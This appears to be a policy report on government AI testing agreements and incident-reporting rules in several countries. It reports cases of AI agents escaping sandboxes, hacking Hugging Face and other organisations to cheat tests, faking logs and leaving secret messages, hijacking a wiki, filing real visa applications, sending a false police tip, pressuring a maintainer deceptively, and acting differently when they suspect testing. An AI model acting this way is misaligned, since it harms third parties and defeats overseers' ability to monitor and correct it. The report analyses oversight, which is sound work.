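The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a move away from regulation in the name of national security, but Tom's Hardware found that the core work stayed largely the same. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Together with the two older agreements, these covered five companies, but not Meta.

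CAISI said at the time that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. It has published only a few. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as CAISI's director four days after starting.

The British government has published memorandums of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all from 2025. They cover much besides safety, such as using AI in public services. OpenAI's is explicitly voluntary and not legally binding. In it, OpenAI promises to share technical information with UK AISI, but the memorandum does not specify which models the institute will see, or how long before release.

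### A framework the public cannot read

In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to create another voluntary arrangement, aimed at the models most capable of hacking. It gives national security agencies 30 days to review these models but no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials had wanted a similar system in the spring, in which the government would get new models first but would not block their release.

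On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to the framework. The administration has no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) explains that outsiders don't know which models it covers or what its thresholds are. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that only a select group of companies know the details. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the threshold as classified and the review as lasting "up to" 30 days. A company could therefore presumably submit a model a week before launch and still be taking part.

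Keeping some of this secret may be reasonable, because a precise threshold for hacking ability could show an adversary what American officials can detect and what worries them most. But secrecy makes the promise hard to check. If a company releases a powerful model without a government test, outsiders can't tell whether the company broke its promise or the model fell below the threshold.

Secrecy also makes it hard to say how voluntary the arrangement is. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a "de facto" licensing system, even though the June order created no license. A company that depends on officials' goodwill, for example because it sells to the government, might not feel free to launch a model while they had concerns. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose early access to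 American models without any British official having a say.

### What government testers have found

In one of the first published tests, the American and British institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. They tested its biological, hacking and software skills, and how well its safeguards worked. The American testers tried jailbreaks that were already public and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, so the model gave answers it should have refused. They noted that other models had similar weaknesses. Anthropic released the model in October, and the institutes published their report about four weeks later.

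In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and found two security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a hidden instruction that took over the agent could have controlled the computer it was using and impersonated the user on websites where that person was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day, and it described them publicly in September. UK AISI meanwhile sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. The contents of most of those reports are not public.

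Neither set of flaws had hurt anyone, so the state laws would not have required a report even if they had been in force. The agreements worked better than a statute in this case because the testers found the problems and the company fixed them quickly.

In July 2026, a UK AISI test of the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went wrong. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. It tried to add harmful code to a real software project unrelated to the test, and it used deception to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

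In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an analysis in which it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not make the model attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement is hard to interpret because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. In its own published assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

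Much of what the testers learned came from conditions that a cautious company would avoid. If the safeguards had been on, or the model had not been connected to the internet, it might never have reached the project, and officials would have known less about how it behaves toward strangers. But the same access exposed an uninvolved person to an attack, so government testers need the kind of containment and monitoring that they recommend to developers.

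### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drafted the text and sent it around before a lunch at the White House, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

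The accord calls for four layers of controls and audits at companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It originally gave no dates, but in early December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | What it is for | Date agreed in December |
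|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

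None of the four layers requires a report to the government. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring missed half of its agents' forbidden actions, the auditor would tell the board committee, and the accord would not require anyone to tell CAISI. In Illinois, by contrast, the state will get a copy of each audit report starting in 2028. The accord also sets no deadline for completing the companies' audits. The Super Intelligence Force separately demanded incident reports in October.

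The accord itself cannot be enforced because it creates no legal requirements and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission off his list of agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. A company could still make parts of the accord binding on itself. For example, if it included the external audit in the safety framework it publishes in California, it would be legally bound to keep that promise.

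Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December dates do not resolve this objection, because each company still sets its own minimum standards. Zuckerberg called the accord a start, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Stan, a working group led by Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, is following up on the accord.

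### The law in the United Kingdom

No UK statute requires developers to report safety findings about frontier models. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. As of 6 December 2026, the government has not turned that promise into law, and UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model or a document.

General laws still apply. A company must usually tell the data protection regulator within 72 hours if a breach exposes personal data and puts people at risk. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, was designed to extend incident reporting to data centers and large IT providers. It covers attacks on their services, not what a model can do. If a private company in London had run UK AISI's July test and got the same result, no AI law would have required it to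 tell the government.

Britain has one of the most experienced government testers, UK AISI, but no law requiring developers to report safety information to the government. If UK AISI lost its access to a company's models, British officials would have to rely on what that company published or reported to other governments.

### Is voluntary access more candid?

Companies may tell a tester things they would hide from a regulator. An engineer who shows CAISI a flaw in a safeguard gets free expert help fixing it, and CAISI cannot fine the company for the flaw. If the same conversation could lead to a penalty, lawyers would want to review every message first. The ChatGPT Agent case supports this argument, because a flaw that engineers fix the day after testers find it would be gone before a formal report reached an official.

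But that case was easy for OpenAI, which had good reason to fix the flaws because they were embarrassing and easy to fix. A voluntary agreement gives a company little reason to disclose a finding that could delay a launch by six months or reveal that staff had ignored a warning. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes what can happen when disclosure is left to the company. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

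Testers also need the company's permission to come back. If an institute published a damaging report just before a launch, the company might refuse its next request for access or limit it to the finished product. That possibility might make the institute cautious even if nobody threatened it. CAISI didn't need permission to test models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, because anyone can download their weights. In September 2025, CAISI published a harsh evaluation, which found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading US models. Rivalry with China may also explain some of the evaluation's frankness.

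Testers and companies also have to agree on what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, notes that loss of control and even chemical and biological capability lack agreed evaluation methods. Under the proposal, CAISI would develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it measures. Those companies know the models best and would probably improve the tests, but they would also gain influence over what counts as a bad result.

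A law could protect the testers' access by requiring developers to submit certain models. It could let CAISI keep most of the details confidential and have a different agency handle penalties, so that the testers would not also be enforcers. OpenAI's proposal would do part of this, since it centers on a mandatory step before release, but the institute warns in its critique that how binding the proposal would be depends on choices left for later.

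## What do China, South Korea and Australia require?

China requires companies to file a safety assessment before opening a generative AI service to the public, and gives network operators as little as one hour to report a serious cybersecurity incident. Both duties mostly concern illegal content and damage to networks. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to send the government the results of their risk management, but it has suspended fines until at least January 2027. Australia plans to make companies report misbehaving AI, but has not yet introduced a bill.

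### China's filing before launch

China's rules on generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could shape opinion or mobilize people, which in practice means almost any chatbot. The company applies to its provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and that office passes the file to the national one. The file includes the assessment, information about the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a bank of test questions. Officials can also try out the model.

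Formally this is a filing, not a license, but companies wait for the CAC to accept it before they launch. The CAC had accepted filings for 302 services by the end of 2024. In the EU, a developer can release a model the same day it sends the AI Office its model report.

A technical document from February 2024, which later became a national standard, sets out what the company must test. It lists 31 risks, most of them kinds of content, such as political material the state forbids, discrimination, breaches of business rules and violations of other people's rights. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

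None of the 31 risks specifically covers whether a model can guide someone through making a chemical weapon or get around its developer's controls. The questions the model should refuse could well include one about nerve gas, but that would test only whether the model refuses, not what it knows.

The rules also exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer whose unreleased model could help make a chemical weapon would therefore not have to file anything. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control, but this official guidance is not binding.

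Once a product launches, the 2023 rules require companies to report "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems, as Wei and Heim note. On that basis, they counted China and the EU as the only two jurisdictions with incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The two mandates have little in common. China's covers illegal content, such as a chatbot's insult to a Chinese leader, while the EU's covers serious incidents, such as a user's death caused by a chatbot's medical advice.

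### One hour or four

The CAC's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents have been in force since 1 November 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), they standardize the procedures, deadlines and contents of reports that older cybersecurity and data laws already required, without adding new substantive obligations. They apply to anyone who runs a network in China, including foreign companies, so they cover AI developers without mentioning them.

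| Who runs the network | First report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical infrastructure | The authority for its sector, and the police | 1 hour |
| Other companies, which would normally include an AI developer | The provincial office of the CAC | 4 hours |

According to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities* (2025), the four hours start when the operator detects the incident. California's 15-day deadline is 90 times as long. A company is unlikely to find the root cause of a break-in within four hours, so the rules let it send the basic facts first and add the rest later. A full account is due within 30 days after the company finishes dealing with the incident.

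China's rules sort cybersecurity incidents into four grades. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) explains that companies must report only incidents in the second-lowest grade, "relatively large", or above, such as a leak of more than a million citizens' personal information. Some law firms interpret the threshold differently, so a cautious company might report smaller incidents too.

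A draft of the official guide to grading network security incidents, *网络安全事件分级指南*, suggests that the regulator worries about the spread of illegal content as well as damage and disruption. An incident gets the top grade if it exposes the personal information of 100 million people, causes direct losses of 100 million yuan (about $14 million), or completely stops critical infrastructure for six hours. It also gets the top grade if attackers tamper with an important website or platform and the illegal content they put there gets a million views.

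### Does a misbehaving model count?

An AI system's malfunction can count as an incident if it causes damage. DLA Piper (2025) summarizes the definition of an incident as an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, and negatively affects the nation, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human error, or a defect in software or hardware. An AI agent that wipes a customer database without instructions is arguably defective software. The definition is wider than the state laws in the US, under which the same event would count only if somebody were hurt or the damage were enormous.

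However, the duty falls on whoever runs the damaged network, as it does under American breach laws. If a developer's agent escapes from a test and wrecks a logistics company's servers, the logistics company has four hours to report. The developer could argue that it has had no incident because its own network is undamaged.

An escape that causes no damage does not count as an incident, and neither does a worrying test result. Theft of model weights is harder to classify because copying them does not disrupt the network. The company would have to decide whether the weights were "important data", a category that Chinese law protects for national security reasons, or whether the theft caused a large enough direct loss to count. Either way, a leading developer would be unwise to keep the theft quiet.

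### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers the largest models, and its implementing decree sets the threshold at 10^26 training operations, the same as California's. The system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of affecting people's lives, safety or basic rights widely and seriously. When the Act took effect, officials knew of no Korean model that met all the conditions, so for now Article 32 is aimed mostly at American companies and future Korean models.

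A company above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life, and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. It must then submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, whose tasks include submitting these results.

The submission resembles the EU's model report more than an incident report. If a company had found that it could not keep users from getting help with a pathogen, an honest assessment would have to include that finding. But Article 32 sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting an incident. A company could deal with an escaped AI agent through the monitoring system the Act requires and not tell the ministry until it next submitted its results.

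The Act also may not cover a model that stays inside the company. It defines an AI developer as a business that develops AI *and provides it*, so a laboratory that had used a model only for its own research could argue that it was not yet covered. However, the duty to manage risks over a system's whole life suggests that the Act does cover such models, because much of that life comes before release.

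The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is a fiftieth of California's. If a company fails to submit the results, the ministry must first investigate and order it to correct the failure. It can fine the company only if the company ignores that order.

South Korea's government has announced a grace period of at least a year, ending no earlier than 22 January 2027. During this period, it will impose no fines and will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of rights. The duties have applied since the law took effect, so a company that submits nothing in 2026 is breaking the law even though it won't be fined.

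### Australia: from data centers to rogue agents

Australia's proposal began in July 2026, when the government set up an Office of AI to design and legislate national standards covering the energy and water that large data centers use and the copyright of Australian creators, according to *Office of AI*, published by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's September consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), is also mostly about data centers. It addresses safety and security under its conditions for training AI in Australia.

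The paper nevertheless contained safety arrangements for frontier models, including a possible duty to report "rogue AI" incidents. In *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, the journalist cmwlsn (2026) was "pleasantly surprised" because experts had been asking for such arrangements for some time and the government had hardly mentioned them.

The idea became much more urgent that same month, when the government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* finds that the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure were "inadequate". The third of its 18 recommendations is that the government *consider* mandatory reporting, with a time limit, of incidents including misaligned behavior and break-ins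 by AI agents.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18. Accepting a recommendation to consider something does not commit a government to much, but Albanese went further on the same day. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that he promised legislation under which every frontier AI company operating in Australia would have to:

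- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- allow independent evaluation of its models
- keep up security controls during both development and deployment

A new regulator would enforce these standards, with significant penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and regular disclosures about each company's safety framework among the requirements. The review raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst violations, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) mentions options for a "failure to prevent" offense. Such an offense would presumably make a company liable for harmful conduct that it had not taken reasonable steps to stop, without requiring proof of what an AI agent intended.

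None of this is law. The government gave no date for introducing the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), and ten days later the regulator was still at the planning stage. As of 6 December 2026, a developer whose agent broke into an Australian government website would have no AI-specific duty to tell the federal government.

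The government has not yet explained the most important details, including what "rapidly" means. "Misaligned behaviour" could cover anything from an agent hacking a ministry to one deleting a file it should have kept, and a regulator that received a report of every deleted file would soon stop reading the reports. The government also has not said whether a company that sells its chatbot in Australia would have to report an escape that happened in California and affected only Americans.

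The review also found a weakness in the government's own procedures, which work well for malicious hacking but were not designed to recognize an event like this one. Agencies were unsure how novel the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. With a legal deadline for reporting, Canberra would have learned of the incident sooner, but officials would still have had to recognize that it was more than an ordinary website intrusion.

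Australia can put only limited pressure on AI developers because the leading ones are all based elsewhere. The review recommends encouraging them to do research, training and safety work in Australia to "maximise leverage". The planned standards also use access to the Australian market as leverage.

### Timing and subject matter

Two findings would reach these three governments very differently:

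| Finding | China | South Korea | Australia, as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test shows that an unreleased model could help make a chemical weapon | No filing before a public launch | Part of the submitted results, if the Act covers the model | Perhaps through the risk assessments |
| An agent breaks into another organization's network and injures nobody | The victim reports within hours, if the damage is large enough | No separate report | The developer reports "rapidly" |

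Of these designs, only a filing before release gives officials a finding while the model can still be kept from the public. China has had such a system since 2023 and uses it mainly to check chatbots' political output. With different tests, the same procedure could examine a model's ability to help with weapons or evade control. No American state has set up such a procedure, which would be harder than changing the tests in an existing one.

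A deadline in hours is better suited to reporting emergencies than to reporting test results. If an AI agent is still moving through a hospital's network, a report filed within four hours can save lives even if it is half wrong.

Australia's duty will probably best fit agents that break into computers, because that is what happened to Australia. No government has yet had to explain to voters why it didn't know about a model that could help make a chemical weapon. The review's wording, "including but not limited to", allows the duty to cover findings about such models, but the bill's drafters will have to include them explicitly.

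## Did the AI incidents of 2026 have to be reported?

No AI incident that became public in 2026 clearly met California's reporting threshold. In the EU, OpenAI probably had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, though lawyers disagree. In most other cases, such as agents filing visa applications or taking over an abandoned website, no law written for frontier models clearly required a report.

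### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off their safety filters and confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

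The dates below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* and Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*:

- **Late May:** a team at OpenAI sees models in testing reach the open internet.
- **June:** an alert goes off, but OpenAI continues the test.
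- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it and that it has told law enforcement. OpenAI contacts Hugging Face the same day, unaware that its own agents are responsible.
- **19 July:** OpenAI finds the attack on its internal systems and starts investigating.
- **20 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face again, about stolen credentials, and realizes that the two companies are dealing with the same incident.
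- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

If the breach was reportable in California, the 15-day reporting period started by 20 July and ended by 4 August. OpenAI's public statement came well before then, so the dispute is about whether OpenAI had to report the breach at all.

### California: was it deception?

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

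Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injury or catastrophic damage, and the breach caused neither. The fourth is deception of the developer. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law and AI, examined its three elements soon after the breach and found each uncertain.

The model must use "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done so, since they got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have simply used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The evidence became stronger in late August, when METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents left secret messages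 for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs clearly subverts monitoring. Snow's comments came about two weeks before these findings were published.

The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, although KQED reported that it expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running.

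Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena find this the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach injured nobody, did limited financial damage, and was far smaller than the catastrophes the law describes. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do. However, the state's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Hundreds of agents carried out such an attack together and falsified records while doing so, which is some evidence that a much larger attack has become more likely.

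The state's answer looks weaker after the August findings than it did at the hearing. But the Attorney General would still struggle to prove in court that the risk had increased, and OpenAI could reasonably say that it had relied on the state's own view.

Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the test is circular, because officials often need the details a report would provide to judge whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous. Arnold and Llerena would instead require a report when an event is unexpected, shows advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or reveals a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face breach would have met all three criteria.

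Neither New York nor Illinois had a reporting duty in force in July, and US federal law did not require a report either. The same breach in January 2027 would raise the same doubts in both states about whether it had to be reported.

A California report could also have left out most of what made the breach worth studying, because the state asks for a short statement. That statement need not mention the warning signs in May or the alert in June. It also need not mention a finding reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. OpenAI chose to publish these findings. The METR and Redwood investigation was also voluntary, and OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked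 or how well the company had responded. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for information about the breach.

### The EU: was the model on the market?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but that does not prove it had to, because a company may report an incident just to be safe. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach had to be reported but that future incidents may not have to be. Other lawyers and analysts doubt that OpenAI was required to report this breach.

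Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the test was internal and the model unreleased. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". He also argues that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to providers of models already on the market.

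That reading is strong for the unreleased model but weak for GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that Sol was released and available in Europe. If it was already on the market there when the agents entered Hugging Face, the exemption no longer covered tests of it. OpenAI says the unreleased model was mainly responsible. But a serious incident is one that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, so a supporting role for Sol could be enough.

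Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports uncertainty over how the provision applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. The real-world testing clause seems a weak basis for a duty to report, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend to test its agents on Hugging Face.

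The European Commission interprets the Act more broadly. It told MLex that internal use of a model, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. In Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission says that the duty to assess and reduce a model's risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

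If every internal test counted as placing a model on the market, Article 2(8) would exempt almost nothing. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that releasing a model also makes a company responsible for what happened during the model's development. The Act partly supports this, because it requires developers to assess risks that arise during development. But the rules would still not cover models that companies never release. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty".

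### The EU: did the breach cause a listed harm?

Even if the Act covered the models, OpenAI had to report the breach only if it led to one of the four harms in the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta think it arguably did not. Nobody was hurt, and a platform for sharing AI models is not obviously critical infrastructure. The remaining two harms are serious harm to property and "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

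The agents did some harm to property when they compromised Hugging Face's servers, but OpenAI could argue that the intrusion was not serious because Hugging Face contained it without help.

Fundamental rights are a better basis for requiring a report if the agents read or copied personal data without permission. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. Whether the incident had to be reported may therefore depend on a fact that only the two companies' investigators could establish.

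OpenAI had also signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission counts such breaches as serious incidents, although its guidance is not binding.

OpenAI probably had to report. One of the models was apparently on the market, the agents had broken into a company that holds user accounts, and the Code specifically mentions cybersecurity breaches. But a court could disagree about the exemption or the harm. If the agents had run only on the unreleased model and entered a server without personal data, the case for a duty to report would be much weaker, although the escape would be just as worrying.

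### The German wiki and RubyGems

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to message one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

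News reports disagree about whether OpenAI filed a report about the wiki. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The Next Web took this to be a report about the wiki. But on 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI had told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident but not about the wiki. Euractiv is probably right, because its article is later and distinguishes between the incidents, while Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report. The reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot check which account is right.

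Euractiv also covers a case from May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said on 11 September that OpenAI agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission confirmed that the AI Office knew about the case but had received no formal incident report.

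Soares says the AI Act required that missing report. The Commission did not say so in its confirmation, and Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. On the known facts, OpenAI probably did not have to report either case, because neither has been shown to have caused a harm on the Act's list.

### Anthropic's models

On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organizations during tests, according to Fortune (2026). Because the intrusions happened during tests, whether they had to be reported in the EU depends, as with Hugging Face, on whether the models were on the market and whether the intrusions caused a listed harm. In California, the intrusions alone would not require a report.

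An Anthropic model was also supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Hoefer reports that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

No AI law required Anthropic to report the applications, but the company told the government about them before the White House demanded such reports. The case would count as a control incident under the voluntary October guidance if the agencies considered the applications significant.

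Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in July. The company reportedly noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A false tip can endanger whoever it describes, but neither the state laws nor the EU Act clearly requires a report unless the tip leads to an injury or another listed harm.

### The Medicare portal and Gemini

After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. OpenAI later apologized and said that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Australia had no law that required AI developers to report a break-in, and California's law would not have covered a break-in that injured nobody.

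When Google disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies, it said the model had treated the credentials it guessed as within the scope of the outside lab's test, according to Soares. If so, the incident may not have involved deceiving Google, in which case it would fall outside the only kind of incident that must be reported in California even if nobody is injured. SB 53 places the reporting duty on the developer, so an outside lab that notices an incident first does not have to tell the state, and Google's 15 days to report might not start until Google learned of the incident.

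The table includes only official notifications that are publicly known.

| Event in 2026 | Detected | Government told | Reportable under which law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI reported to the AI Office | EU: probably. California: officials say no |
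| Anthropic models enter three organizations | By 31 July | Anthropic gave the AI Office documents by mid-October | EU: unclear. California: no |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | By early October | Anthropic told the US government by early October | None |
| Anthropic model sends false police tip, July | Late September | Police, early October | None |
| OpenAI agents take over German wiki, spring | Weeks before 5 September | Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed an EU report | EU: probably not. California: no |
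| OpenAI agents use RubyGems, May | By 11 September | AI Office knew by 18 September, without a formal report | EU: probably not. California: no |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | About a month before OpenAI told Australia | Australia, by email | None clearly |
| Gemini enters three companies during outside test | About two months before 18 September | No report publicly known | EU: unclear. California: probably not |

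### A clock that starts at discovery

The false police tip shows a weakness in reporting deadlines that start at discovery. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the tip and then told the police fairly quickly. Such deadlines limit only how long a developer takes to report an incident after discovering it, however long the discovery took.

The deadline for reporting an incident under SB 53 depends on when the developer notices it. Suppose a false tip had sent officers to the wrong house and somebody had been injured, and the event therefore counted as a loss of control under the law. A developer that read its agents' logs every day might notice on 12 July and would have to report by 27 July. A developer that checked them once a quarter might notice on 28 September and would have until 13 October. Both would comply by meeting those deadlines. If a developer never checked the logs and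 so never noticed the incident, it would have nothing to report.

The company with the best monitoring would file the most reports. Officials might then see it as more dangerous than a competitor whose agents did the same things unnoticed.

New York's earlier starting point does not solve this, because a company cannot learn of an incident from logs that nobody has read. The EU Act goes further. According to the text quoted by act legal, it requires developers to "keep track of" serious incidents as well as report them. A developer that did no monitoring could therefore breach the Act without discovering an incident. In California, the lack of monitoring would be a violation only if the developer had promised monitoring in its safety framework.

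Incident reports in California include the date, so officials would at least see that more than two months had passed in a case like the police tip.

### How the incidents came to light

The public learned about these incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. GovAI takes this as a sign of important gaps in the reporting rules. The evidence is only suggestive, because mandatory reports are mostly confidential and a government could have received one that the public has never heard about.

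Nobody can calculate the share of incidents that goes unreported from these cases, because the total is unknown. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other developers' silence did not mean they had had none. By late September, Google and Meta had also disclosed incidents.

The cases also cannot show which company is the most careless. OpenAI appears in four of the table's eight rows. Its containment may have been worse than its competitors', but it may also have run more agents. After July, researchers also had more reason to look for other incidents involving OpenAI.

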